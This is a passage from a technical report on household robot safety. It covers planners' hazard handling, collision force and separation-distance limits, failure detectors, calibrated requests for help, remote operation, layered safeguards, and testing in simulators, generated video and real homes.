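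Weak models are a less likely explanation for other results. Changing only the prompt raised GPT-4o's safe success rate on IS-Bench from 33.8% to 67.5%, so the model already had much of the ability it needed. Increasing model size alone also doesn't close the gap between naming hazards and removing them. On SafetyALFRED, with the written description, going from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to the 72-billion-parameter version raised the share of hazards named by 10.9 percentage points but the share removed by only 4.3.

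The two main benchmarks seem to support different explanations of why models act unsafely. Lu and colleagues conclude that models mainly fail to notice risks, because they follow safety conditions well once they have them. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that models notice hazards but don't act on them. Both could be right, since a model may be able to name a hazard when asked but not bring it up while planning something else. Putting the hazard into the planner's prompt helps in both benchmarks, but an exact condition that the robot must meet appears to work better than a loose warning from a second model.

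Part of the problem may be how developers define the end of a task. The planning prompt in IS-Bench instructed the model to output "done" as soon as its actions had completed the task. If the task is to cook a sausage and put it on a plate, a model that follows this instruction literally will stop once the sausage is on the plate, even if the burner is still on.

A developer could change that rule without a better model. Whenever the planner opens a door or lights a burner, an ordinary program could add "close it" or "turn it off" to a list, and keep the planner from ending the task until the list is empty. About three quarters of the risks in IS-Bench call for a precaution after an action, and many are this simple. The list can't help with the bottle of oil, which the planner has to detect and move before it lights the burner.

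## What protects people when the model is wrong?

A checklist can make a planner turn off a burner, but it can't protect a child the planner hasn't noticed. Other protections still can, because they depend on the robot's weight, speed and distance from people rather than on what its models recognise.

### A light, soft and slow body

A collision is less dangerous if the robot is light and slow. Its kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. The product page for 1X's *NEO* lists a weight of 66 pounds (30 kilograms), a soft polymer lattice over the hardware and covered joints that can't pinch a finger. The robot would have about 29 joules of kinetic energy at its listed walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and about 575 joules, nearly 20 times as much, at its top running speed of 6.2 metres per second. Its hands can move at 8 metres per second, and the page doesn't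 list a reduced speed limit for when people are close.

1X also gives a head injury criterion below 250. This measure, used in car crash tests, combines how sharply a head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts. The number is hard to interpret without knowing which part of the robot hit the head, how fast it was moving and whether the head was an adult's or a child's.

Buyers can't assume that every humanoid limits its force to a safe level. In a lawsuit described in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure alleged that the company's humanoids could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

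A separate sensor can stop the robot before it touches anyone. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common factory setup in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot moves at full speed when both fields are empty, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field. If the fields end at 0.8 and 1.8 metres, the robot moves at half speed when a person is 1.3 metres away.

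The scanner measures only distance, so gaps in a model's training can't make it miss a toddler. But it would also stop the robot for a chair pulled out from the table. And because it scans a flat horizontal plane, a scanner set at shin height would miss a hand reaching across the counter.

An emergency stop button is simple, but somebody has to see the danger and reach the button in time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid test cell where the button supplements a light curtain, a row of beams across the open side of the work area. After either one stops the robot, the robot stays still until a person confirms that it may continue.

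### How hard a robot may touch someone

A robot that always stops 0.8 metres away can't hand anyone a cup. The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 allows robots working close to people to touch them if the contact stays below certain limits. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, unintended contact must not go beyond the point where pain begins. The limits differ between impacts, where the force rises and falls quickly, and pinching, where it builds up slowly and persists. The specification bans sharp shapes on the robot's surface, so staying within these limits doesn't make it safe for a robot holding a kitchen knife to bump into someone.

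*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The engineer treats the body part as a spring and requires that the energy of the impact not compress it beyond the permitted force:

½μ*v*² ≤ *F*²/(2*k*), so *v* ≤ *F*/√(μ*k*)

*F* is the force limit for the body part, *k* is the body part's stiffness, and μ = *m*<sub>r</sub>*m*<sub>h</sub>/(*m*<sub>r</sub> + *m*<sub>h</sub>) combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose both masses are 5 kilograms, the stiffness is 40,000 newtons per metre and the limit is 150 newtons. The robot may then move at up to 0.47 metres per second.

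Estimates of the force at which pain begins come from experiments on volunteers. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* had 37 people indicate when an impact started to hurt, and used the 75th percentile of the results as the representative value. This value differed considerably from those in other studies, which had used different contact conditions. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* also used the 75th percentile and found that pain began at lower values than the limits in ISO/TS 15066.

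Choosing the 75th percentile of the forces at which pain began is less cautious than it sounds, because three quarters of the volunteers were already in pain at that force. But pain isn't injury, and very few of the volunteers who continued to the most pain they could bear had minor bruises.

The standards organisation ISO (2025) moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. The rules on separation distance are in a binding annex, while the contact limits are in an annex for information only. Neither was meant for children. The introduction describes the people around the robot as "working adults" in places that exclude the public or restrict its access. The standard does not cover household products or service robots that the public can approach.

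The companion standard for the robot itself has a new class for very weak robots, whose controls face reduced requirements, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. ISO excludes household use from that standard too, so the class does not cover even a light home robot. A maker can still apply the industrial limits to a home robot, but meeting them is not evidence that the robot is safe for a family.

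A robot's hand moving at counter height, about 90 centimetres, would hit an adult's hip but a three-year-old's face. A toddler also may not pull away or be able to say what hurts. Researchers can't easily measure children's pain limits the way they measure adults', because that would mean hitting children until it hurt.

A developer who adapts the formula carelessly can also get a misleading result. If the child's body part has an effective mass of 2.5 kilograms and nothing else changes, the permitted speed rises from 0.47 to 0.58 metres per second, because a lighter body moves away more easily. If the developer also halves the force limit, the speed falls to 0.29 metres per second. It falls further, to 0.17, if the child is standing against a cupboard and can't move away.

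### How far away a robot must stop

When contact isn't acceptable, the robot has to stop before the person reaches it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula in ISO/TS 15066 for the protective distance as a sum of six terms. If the speeds are constant, it becomes

*S* = *v*<sub>h</sub>(*T*<sub>r</sub> + *T*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub>*T*<sub>r</sub> + *B* + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>

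The person moves at speed *v*<sub>h</sub> during the system's reaction time *T*<sub>r</sub> and the robot's stopping time *T*<sub>s</sub>. The robot moves at speed *v*<sub>r</sub> until it starts to brake, then travels the braking distance *B*. The last three terms are margins: *C* for how far a person can reach in before the sensor responds, and *Z*<sub>d</sub> and *Z*<sub>r</sub> for errors in locating the person and the robot.

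Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 0.5 metres per second. The robot needs 0.3 seconds and 0.1 metres to stop. Before the margins, the distances in metres are:

| Reaction time | Person's movement | Robot's movement before braking | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 s | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.63 |
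| 1 s | 2.08 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.68 |
| 4.1 s | 7.04 | 2.05 | 0.10 | 9.19 |

Every extra second of reaction time adds 2.1 metres to the clear space a robot needs. The last row uses the average time the VLM in Ravichandran and colleagues' system took to write its rules. A robot that relied on such a model to stop for people would need more than nine metres of clear space, which very few kitchens have.

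Slowing the robot doesn't solve this, because the person covers most of the distance. If the robot takes one second to react, a person walks 1.6 metres before it responds, even if it can stop instantly.

The reaction time must also include the wait for the sensor, as in the version of the formula in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*. ER 2 is limited to one picture per second, so a person can walk 1.6 metres during this wait alone. Hansen and Xu write that ER 2 has the sub-second latency that safe robot operation requires. But at the speeds in the table, a delay just under one second still means a distance of nearly 2.7 metres.

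Developers can make the distance look shorter by assuming that people move slowly or that the system responds quickly. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people move at no more than 0.8 metres per second, because its workspace is small. This assumption would cut the 0.79 metres in the table to 0.47, but it would not change how fast people actually walk. According to the trade publication Motion and Mechatronics, the current standard for placing safety sensors, ISO 13855:2024, uses 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for arms and hands. A developer who measures the response time has to use the slowest of ten measurements, not the model's average delay.

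The safety distance around a robot can change as it moves. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot with an invisible sphere around each part of its arm. The system recalculates the spheres every 0.1 seconds, enlarging them as the arm speeds up. The resulting interruptions added 11% to production time. The delay would probably be greater in a home, where people walk past the robot all day.

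A legged robot has to stay balanced as it stops, so a fast sensor alone isn't enough to protect people. In Ding and colleagues' cell for a Unitree G1, the light curtain, safety computer and wireless link normally need at most about 0.1 seconds, but the robot then takes 0.3 to 1 second to come to rest. They put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds, during which a person could walk nearly 1.8 metres in a cell that measures only 3 by 1.5 metres.

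Nobody can yet state how reliable that last step is. Siemens calculates that an ordinary emergency stop that cuts the power fails dangerously about once in 136 million hours (7.35 × 10<sup>−9</sup> dangerous failures per hour). Ding and colleagues at Siemens can't give such a figure for the humanoid because its stop depends on the maker's balancing software.

A slow vision-language model (VLM) can still make a robot safer if it acts early. It could detect a child in the kitchen and lower the speed limit for the next hour, while a fast sensor handles the stops. The VLM should only make the limits stricter. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that locates people with AI models and lets the robot speed up when everyone is far enough away. This saves time in a factory, but if such a model misses a person, the robot may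 speed up when it should slow down.

### Detecting that a policy is about to fail

Speed and distance limits don't help when a robot is about to drop a pan, so some developers add a failure detector, which estimates during a task whether the robot will succeed.

A VLA computes thousands of intermediate numbers as it turns camera images into movements. *SAFE* (2025) found that these numbers indicate whether a task is going well, and that they do so in a similar way across tasks. Its detector, trained on successful and failed task attempts, converts the numbers into a single score for the likelihood of failure. The detector was tested with OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, in simulation and on real robots, using tasks that were not in its training data. It gave the best trade-off between accuracy and speed of detection among the methods compared. When the score gets too high, the robot can stop, go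 back a step or ask for help.

The alarm threshold is hard to set because a score that is normal while an arm is feeling for a handle may be a warning sign once the arm has lifted the pan. *SAFECAST* (2026), which builds on SAFE, uses a threshold that changes during the task. The developer records a set of calibration runs, computes the score at every moment and chooses a rate α that reflects how much risk is acceptable. If the calibration runs are all successes and α is 10%, about one in ten later successes will cross the threshold and cause a false alarm. Setting α does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures.

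Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks and fails at 25. A detector that catches 80% of failures and interrupts 10% of successes would catch 20 of the failures and raise seven or eight false alarms. If a better policy fails at only two tasks, the same detector would catch one or two failures and raise about ten false alarms. As the policy improves, a larger share of the alarms would be false, so people would have more reason to ignore them.

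A new home can also make the scores less reliable, because both the policy and the detector are working with unfamiliar pictures. To address this, SAFECAST adds contrast sets to the training and calibration. The examples in these sets, like HomeGuard's paired pictures, differ in a small but decisive way, which should teach the detector to ignore an unfamiliar background.

Even a perfect failure detector would miss many dangers, because it predicts whether the task will fail, not whether someone will get hurt. For example, it would not flag a robot that washes a knife while a phone is in the sink, or one that carries a full cup over a laptop and happens not to spill it, because both robots complete their tasks.

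### Asking for help at a calibrated rate

A planner that asks about everything is useless, and one that never asks will sometimes guess wrong. KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Robots That Ask For Help*, was the first well-known method to let a developer set how often such a planner may be wrong. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that turns a model's probabilities into a short list of answers. For a single decision, it works like this:

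1. The developer collects *n* situations like those the robot will meet, say 99, and a person marks the right action in each.
2. For each situation, the planner lists a few possible actions, and the language model gives each one a probability.
3. The developer gives each situation a score of 1 minus the probability of the right action. A high score means that the model thought the right action unlikely.
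4. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate ε, say 10%, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off *q* is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 situations, this is the 90th score.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.
6. If exactly one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

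Suppose *q* is 0.8, so the robot keeps every action to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.2. Someone asks it to heat the soup in the microwave, and there are two bowls of soup, one ceramic and one metal. If the model assigns 0.55 to the ceramic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, the robot keeps both options and asks which bowl to heat. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, it heats the ceramic bowl without asking.

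The guarantee holds if the new situation is drawn in the same way as the 99 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right action is on the list.

The procedure controls the error rate but doesn't limit how many questions the robot asks. A robot with a weak model can meet the same 10% error target as one with a strong model by asking far more often. A lower error rate also requires more data. To allow only one error in a thousand, the developer needs at least 999 labelled situations.

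The 10% is an average over all situations, so the robot could be right about nearly every plate and wrong about most medicines. The right action on the list is the one somebody labelled as right, so it is only as safe as that person's judgement. The guarantee also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly, so it offers no protection when a tired parent says yes without looking.

The ranking argument fails in a new home because the situations there no longer come from the same source as the calibration data. Suppose a quarter of them are of a kind the developer never included, perhaps because the family cooks with unfamiliar equipment. If the robot's list still contains the right action in 90% of the other situations but never in the unfamiliar ones, the overall rate falls to 0.75 × 90%, or 67.5%.

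The robot won't necessarily ask more questions to make up for this. In a situation it has never encountered, its model can assign a high probability to a wrong action, so the robot would seem sure of itself to the family.

Recalibrating in each home would help, but collecting 99 labelled situations would take almost three weeks at five a day. The robot can't rely only on the answers to its own questions, because it asks only when it is unsure, and those answers leave out the cases in which it was confidently wrong. Someone would have to check a random sample of its decisions, including the ones that looked fine.

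### What a remote operator can catch

If nobody is at home to answer, the robot can contact a remote operator. In 1X's version, called Scheduled Expert Mode, a company expert remotely supervises NEO at scheduled times during complex chores it doesn't know, and helps it learn. The mode is mainly a way to finish and teach chores rather than a safeguard, because the expert won't be watching if a child runs into the kitchen outside a scheduled session.

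During a session, an operator can catch hazards that models often miss, such as a pill on the floor or a bottle of oil next to a burner, and can judge whether an odd request makes sense. But the operator sees only what the cameras show, so neither the operator nor the planner can see a knife under a cushion. Operators also make mistakes at the controls, as the staff member did at the museum in Xiangyang. NEO's owners can also pilot the robot from anywhere with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset, and they may have had no training.

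Remote operators respond too slowly to protect people from sudden movements. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 0.6 seconds to react and the command takes another 0.2 seconds to reach the robot, the total reaction time is one second and the protective distance is again 2.68 metres. This assumes the operator is already watching. An operator who has just answered a request may need ten seconds to understand the scene, and the robot has to stay safe on its own until then.

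The robot also has to stay safe if it loses its connection to the safety computer. Ding and colleagues used a watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop if the computer's regular signal doesn't arrive. They cut the connection in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but even a system that failed one time in five could plausibly pass all twelve trials.

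The robot in that test was moving a one-inch cube, and standing still was a safe response. A home robot holding a pan of hot oil would need a better response. The timer is also hard to set for a home, because a short one stops the robot whenever the wifi briefly drops, while a long one lets it keep moving without supervision. NEO has a 5G connection as well as wifi, which should make complete losses of connection rarer.

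NEO's privacy rules limit what a remote operator can do for safety. According to *1X's NEO Home Robot Launches*, an article written partly with ChatGPT, the owner must consent each time an operator connects and can end the session at any moment. The lights on the robot's ears change colour while the operator is in control. These rules are sensible, but a visitor may not know what the colours mean, and no operator can step in during an emergency unless the owner is there to consent. Constant human supervision would require a continuous camera feed from people's homes.

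Having human operators answer robots' requests for help would also take a lot of staff. If 10,000 robots each asked for help ten times a day and each request took two minutes, the operators would work about 3,300 hours a day, or more than 400 eight-hour shifts. Many requests would come at once around dinner time, when kitchens are busiest and a long wait is most dangerous.

### When several safeguards fail together

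Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only if the holes line up. The company groups the safeguards into semantic, physical and operational ones, which roughly means judging what is dangerous, controlling the robot's body and managing how people use it.

How much protection extra safeguards add depends on whether they miss different hazards. If three safeguards each miss 10% of hazards independently, all three miss only 0.1%. But if one hazard in a hundred defeats all three, they miss at least 1% together, ten times as much, even though each still misses only 10% when tested alone.

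Google's semantic safeguards probably have some of the same weaknesses. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the planner and the vision-language-action model in that generation both get their knowledge of the world from Gemini. Having one check the other would therefore add little where Gemini's training has a gap.

The table shows how some common problems would affect a home robot's safeguards, assuming that its laser sensor works independently of its cameras.

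| Problem | Planner, motion filter and failure detector | Remote operator | Separate laser sensor | Light body and force limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam or grease on the cameras | Likely to fail | Sees little | Works, unless it is dirty too | Work |
| Main computer crashes | Fail | Loses control | Works if it has its own computer | Work if the motors enforce them |
| Wifi drops out | Fail if they run in the cloud | Loses contact | Works | Work |
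| Battery dies | Fail | Loses contact | Fails | Body stays soft, but may fall |
| Robot is carrying hot oil | May work | May notice | Stops the arm, but may spill the oil | Little help |

A safeguard can also make a mistake worse if it relies on the same faulty perception it is meant to compensate for. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, and its planner, relying on that software, pulled over instead of staying where it was. Pulling over is usually the cautious choice. A home robot could make a similar mistake by backing away from a child and into a second child it had not detected.

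The simple physical protections in the table keep working through the most failures, but they are weakest against hot oil, where people most need the robot to recognize what it is holding. If a maker can't rely on the robot to do that, it can still block the task. According to the article on NEO's launch, 1X had disabled the robot's cooking features for safety.

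## How is a robot tested for rooms and people it has never met?

Blocking every risky task would leave a home robot with little to do, since even unloading a dishwasher involves knives, wet glass, an open door at shin height and a family walking past. The maker can't test the robot in every buyer's kitchen, so it needs a small set of trials that shows how the robot is likely to behave in kitchens where it hasn't been tested.

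### A test plan for a dishwasher

The maker can start by listing what differs between kitchens and choosing a usual setting and two changes for each item.

| What varies | Usual setting | One change | Another change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object place | Plates in the lower rack | Every plate shifted by 10 cm | A glass half hidden behind a pan |
| Object type | Ceramic plates | Clear glasses | Knives with their points up |
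| Lighting | Daylight | One dim lamp | Low sun shining into the camera |
| Layout | Cupboard above the dishwasher | Cupboard across the room | Narrow kitchen with no space to turn |
| Person | Nobody | An adult reaching into the rack | A crawling child, simulated or played by a dummy |
| Interruption | None | Somebody takes the plate from the gripper | Somebody says "stop" on the way to the cupboard |

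*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) sorts the changes a robot may face by whether they affect what it sees, what the instruction means or how it has to move. One change can affect several of these, so there are seven possible combinations. A dim lamp affects only what the robot sees, while a taller glass also affects how it has to move. A test that changes only the lighting and the wallpaper would cover one of the seven combinations.

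The maker first tests the robot in 13 setups: the usual one and 12 others that each change one thing. *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, runs 20 trials in the usual setup and 20 for each of four kinds of change. Every policy gets the same starting positions in the same order, so no policy can score higher because it happened to get easier ones.

The size of each change matters too. In its real-robot trials, *GuidedVLA* (2026) moved objects only about 2 centimetres from their usual place, far less than a family would. *RoboLab* (2026) moved them up to 30 centimetres in simulation. It also shifted the cameras, and found that policies often succeeded only if the wrist camera stayed close to its usual position. A maker might easily forget to test what happens after somebody knocks that camera.

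Changing one thing at a time can miss problems that arise only in combination. Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time in the usual setup, 85% in dim light and 80% with clear glasses. If the two changes had separate effects, it would succeed with glasses in dim light about

0.90 × (0.85/0.90) × (0.80/0.90) ≈ 76%

of the time. If the real figure is 40%, dim light makes glasses especially hard to handle, and neither of the earlier tests could have revealed it.

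The table allows 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 combinations. Testing each one ten times, at five minutes a trial, would take one robot about 15 working weeks. A statistical design called an orthogonal array needs only 18 setups to include every pair of settings exactly twice. It can still miss a danger that requires three things at once, such as a knife, low sun and a crawling child, so the maker should add the combinations that look most dangerous.

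### Letting earlier results choose the next trial

Another way to reduce the number of trials is to choose each one based on the results so far. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied the table's height, the camera's position and an object's position on an 11 by 11 grid. After each trial, a statistical model predicted the robot's score for every untried setup and estimated the uncertainty of each prediction. They then ran the trial expected to reduce the uncertainty most.

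One model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar setups produce similar scores. The similarity of two setups is proportional to exp(−*r*²), where *r* is the distance between them after the model has scaled each factor by how much it affects the score. A trial with a plate in one corner therefore also helps predict the scores for nearby positions.

Liao and colleagues checked the method by running 2,331 real trials across three tasks and comparing the predictions with the full results. With a limit of 100 trials, using the method to choose which ones to run typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with choosing at random. The researchers also criticise the usual practice of running fewer than 15 trials per task and recording only pass or fail.

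Assuming that a robot will behave similarly in similar situations is riskier when testing safety than when measuring success rates. A robot might carry a knife safely from nine positions in the rack but swing it past somebody's face from the tenth, because its elbow has to go around an open door. The maker can use adaptive testing to map where the robot drops plates, but should still test the dangerous positions directly.

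### What to record in each trial

The maker needs separate counts of task successes, contacts, near misses, false stops and requests for help. For example, a robot that hit six people could still unload 80 dishwashers out of 100, the same success rate as one that touched nobody.

A robot can earn a high partial score despite a serious failure. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated homes, a robot scores 1 for finishing a task and otherwise scores the share of goals it met, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026). If unloading a dishwasher counted as ten goals, one per item, a robot that put away nine items and dropped the carving knife on the floor would score 0.9.

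A test that counts near misses has to define them. *HARP-Bench* (2026), a simulated test of robot arms working beside people, reports how often the robot hits a person, how close it comes and what share of the time it is within 10 centimetres. The paper states that the 10-centimetre threshold is its own choice and not a safety standard. The threshold also ignores speed. A gripper 10 centimetres away and approaching at half a metre per second will touch the person in 0.2 seconds, whereas a gripper at rest may be harmless. To account for this, the robot's maker could divide the distance by the closing speed and count anything below, say, half a second as a near miss.

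Each rate must also be calculated from only the trials in which the event could have happened. If 20 of 100 trials include a person, three contacts mean a rate of 15%, not 3%. False stops must be counted only in trials where nobody was in danger. For each request for help, the maker should record whether the robot needed the answer.

A tester will sometimes have to step in to prevent harm. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) recommends reporting this as a rescue, not as harm the robot prevented by itself. For example, if a tester presses the stop button while the robot is swinging a knife towards a dummy, the robot has failed the trial even if the knife hits nothing.

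### Kitchens and people in a physics simulator

A physics simulator stores the position, speed and weight of every object and calculates in tiny time steps how they move and push on one another. It also draws what the robot's cameras would see. A developer can send the same simulated child along the same path a thousand times, change only the robot's software and measure the exact distance between child and robot at every moment.

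Simulation also provides more rooms than a laboratory could build. *RoboCasa365* (2026) contains 365 everyday tasks and 2,500 kitchens, while real tests are limited by the number of robots and rooms, according to *X2Real* (2026). The BEHAVIOR Challenge uses OmniGibson, the simulator behind IS-Bench, for 100 activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The challenge's 2026 edition cut the time limit from twice the average length of a human demonstration to one and a half times. The shorter limit rewards speed, so a robot that waited for a child to leave the kitchen could run out of time.

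A simulated person is usually a digital skeleton, covered with a skin, that plays back recorded movements. *Virtual Community* (2025), a simulated town for people and robots, has more than 2,000 such recordings. When a person picks something up, the software fixes the object to the hand instead of calculating the grip. It also ends a person's movement when it detects a possible collision. This is convenient in a virtual town, but in a safety test a simulated child might stop just before running into the robot.

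Most simulated people don't react to the robot. Those in *HARP-Bench* follow a script, and those in *SONG* (2026), a test of robots moving through crowds, look almost photorealistic but do not slow down or step aside. Real people avoid some collisions by stepping aside and cause others by coming over to look, so the simulated collision rate could be too high or too low. *PACT* (2026) gave ten simulated household members different personalities to test when a robot asks what they want, but these personalities are also synthetic. *HRIBench* (2026), another benchmark with simulated people, warns against treating it as a real-world safety evaluation.

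Simulators are most useful when the developer needs to know exactly what touched what. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses a simulator's contact signals, rather than hand-labeled images, to test whether a vision-language model can tell from the camera view that the robot is touching something or about to.

Simulators model wet, soft and slippery things less well. A glass fresh from the dishwasher may slip out of the gripper, but a simulated glass slips only if the developer has set the friction low enough. Many simulators don't model the water that pools in the base of an upturned mug, which can drip onto the floor and make somebody slip. Real trials also include camera noise and motor delays without anybody having to add them. Simulators are therefore useful for finding dangerous behaviour, but a robot that behaves well in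 one may still make mistakes with real objects.

### Testing in a generated video

A video generator can replace the simulator's hand-built rooms. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team further trained its video model, Veo 2, on recordings of robots. The resulting model takes the current camera images and a planned sequence of arm positions, then generates what the cameras would show if the arms moved that way.

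To test a policy in a changed scene, the team did the following:

1. It took a photo from the camera above a real table.
2. An image editor changed the photo according to a written description, for example by adding a pink brush.
3. Another version of Veo produced matching pictures for the robot's other three cameras.
4. The policy received the four pictures and an instruction, such as putting the brush in a bowl, and planned its next movements.
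5. The video model generated the result, and the policy used the new pictures to plan again.
6. After eight seconds, a person watched the video and marked it as a success or a failure.

The policy responds to its own mistakes, as it would on a real table. If the gripper pushes the bowl away, the next pictures should show the bowl in its new place.

The team compared the video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a box with a two-armed robot. The tests in ordinary scenes used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including some with spelling mistakes. The model ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than those in the real trials.

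For the changed scenes, the team added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then rebuilt those scenes with real props. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, unrelated numbers would correlate at least that strongly about 7% of the time.

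The team also scored how badly the predictions got the order wrong. They found the largest real difference in success rate that the predictions reversed for each kind of change, then averaged those differences. The average was 0.06, or six percentage points, so any mistakes in the order were between changes with fairly similar effects.

The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put the pink brush in the bowl, it reached for a banana, which had appeared in its training. The LIBERO-PRO arms made a similar mistake, picking up soup instead of salad dressing.

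### Hands and scissors that aren't there

Generated scenes are especially useful for tests that could hurt somebody. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to screen its scenarios and kept only those that contained a hazard, needed both the picture and the request to be understood, and left something unclear, such as which of two bottles to pick up. The team excluded openly dangerous orders, such as pouring bleach on electronics, because a filter can block those before the robot moves.

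In one scenario, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was close to the block. It reached for the block and touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop that still had scissors lying on it. When the team rebuilt both scenes with real props, the robot did the same things.

These findings are valuable because nobody had to risk injury to get them. But the study gives examples but no rate, so it doesn't show how often the policy is unsafe or how many dangers the video model would miss.

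The video model also makes mistakes. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The team says contact with small objects is still hard to generate. If an object can appear by mistake, a person's hand could presumably vanish just before the gripper reaches it, which would make a dangerous movement look safe.

Eight seconds is another serious limit. It might be long enough to capture a robot lifting one plate out of a dishwasher, but not to capture the robot tripping over the open door two minutes later because it forgot the door was there.

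The method's low predicted success rates don't make it cautious, because a simulated robot that fails to pick up a knife never carries it past somebody. A set of videos that shows no safety failures therefore isn't evidence that the robot is safe. The maker should use generated videos to look for such failures, and confirm any it finds with props.

### Three homes that supplied no training data

Testing in real homes exposes a robot to things that nobody thought to put in a simulator, such as stiff drawers, odd corners and worn handles. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that were not in the training data, and *π0.5* (2025) describes the procedure in unusual detail. The robot had two arms on a wheeled base. The testers used three real homes, as well as mock kitchens and bedrooms where they could repeat a setup more exactly.

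There were four tasks, usually with ten trials of each, and a points system for partial success:

| Task | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Put four dishes in the sink | 1 for picking up each dish, 1 for placing it in the sink | 8 |
| Put an item in a drawer | 1 each for picking it up, opening the drawer, putting it in and closing the drawer | 4 |
| Put clothing in the laundry basket | 1 each for picking it up, getting it into or onto the basket and getting it fully inside | 3 |
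| Make the bed | 1 each for straightening the blanket and placing two pillows, 2 more for neatness | 5 |

The robot did the first three of these tasks in the real homes. The paper reports that the robot succeeded consistently in each home, and that its scores in the mock rooms were representative of those in real ones. Many of the tasks lasted two to five minutes, far longer than the clips in the Veo study.

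*π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's post about its own model, describes a further test in which the robot had to pick the right object out of five and put it away in a kitchen it had never seen. With familiar kinds of object, the robot chose the right one 86% of the time and put it in the right place 83% of the time. With unfamiliar kinds, both figures were 94%. The difference probably comes from the tasks rather than the objects, because the familiar objects also had to go in a sink, while the unfamiliar ones only went in a drawer.

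The company then varied the number of homes in the training data from 3 to 104. Every version saw the same number of distinct examples, so the comparison shows the effect of more varied homes, not more data. Average scores in the mock rooms generally rose with the number of homes. With 104 homes, the model did about as well as a version trained in the test rooms.

This is the best evidence so far that a robot can learn to work in homes it has never seen. It suggests that once the training data covered about 100 homes, unfamiliarity was no longer the main reason the robot failed at these four tasks. But all four tasks were in the training data, and an average over 40 trials can't show how the robot copes with rare dangers.

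The scores are also a poor measure of safety. A robot that picked up all four dishes and dropped them on the floor would get 4 points out of 8, the same as one that put two dishes in the sink. The unfamiliar objects included a pill bottle and two kinds of lighter, and the robot got full credit for putting them in a drawer, even one a toddler could open. The robot had no separate collision detection, and the scoring system deducts no points for hitting a cupboard or a person.

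The testers excluded some trials that they had cancelled because of robot failures, lack of time or other causes. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing two models, but a safety test has to include them, because the maker needs to know about failures such as a robot breaking down while holding a knife. The company also published videos of people interfering with the robot while it worked, but did not report how often it reacted well.

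Newer trials have expanded the range of tasks more than the number of homes. Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms in 2026. A February report, Physical Intelligence (2026), describes two partner companies using π0.6 for longer, but in businesses rather than homes. In a San Francisco laundromat, training on the partner's data as well halved the number of times remote staff had to step in per load. A packing robot in a warehouse worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Counting interventions would be just as useful in a home.

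### Comparing policies at seven universities

A maker that tests its own robot chooses the rooms, the tasks and what counts as success. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven universities make those choices, using the same model of robot arm.

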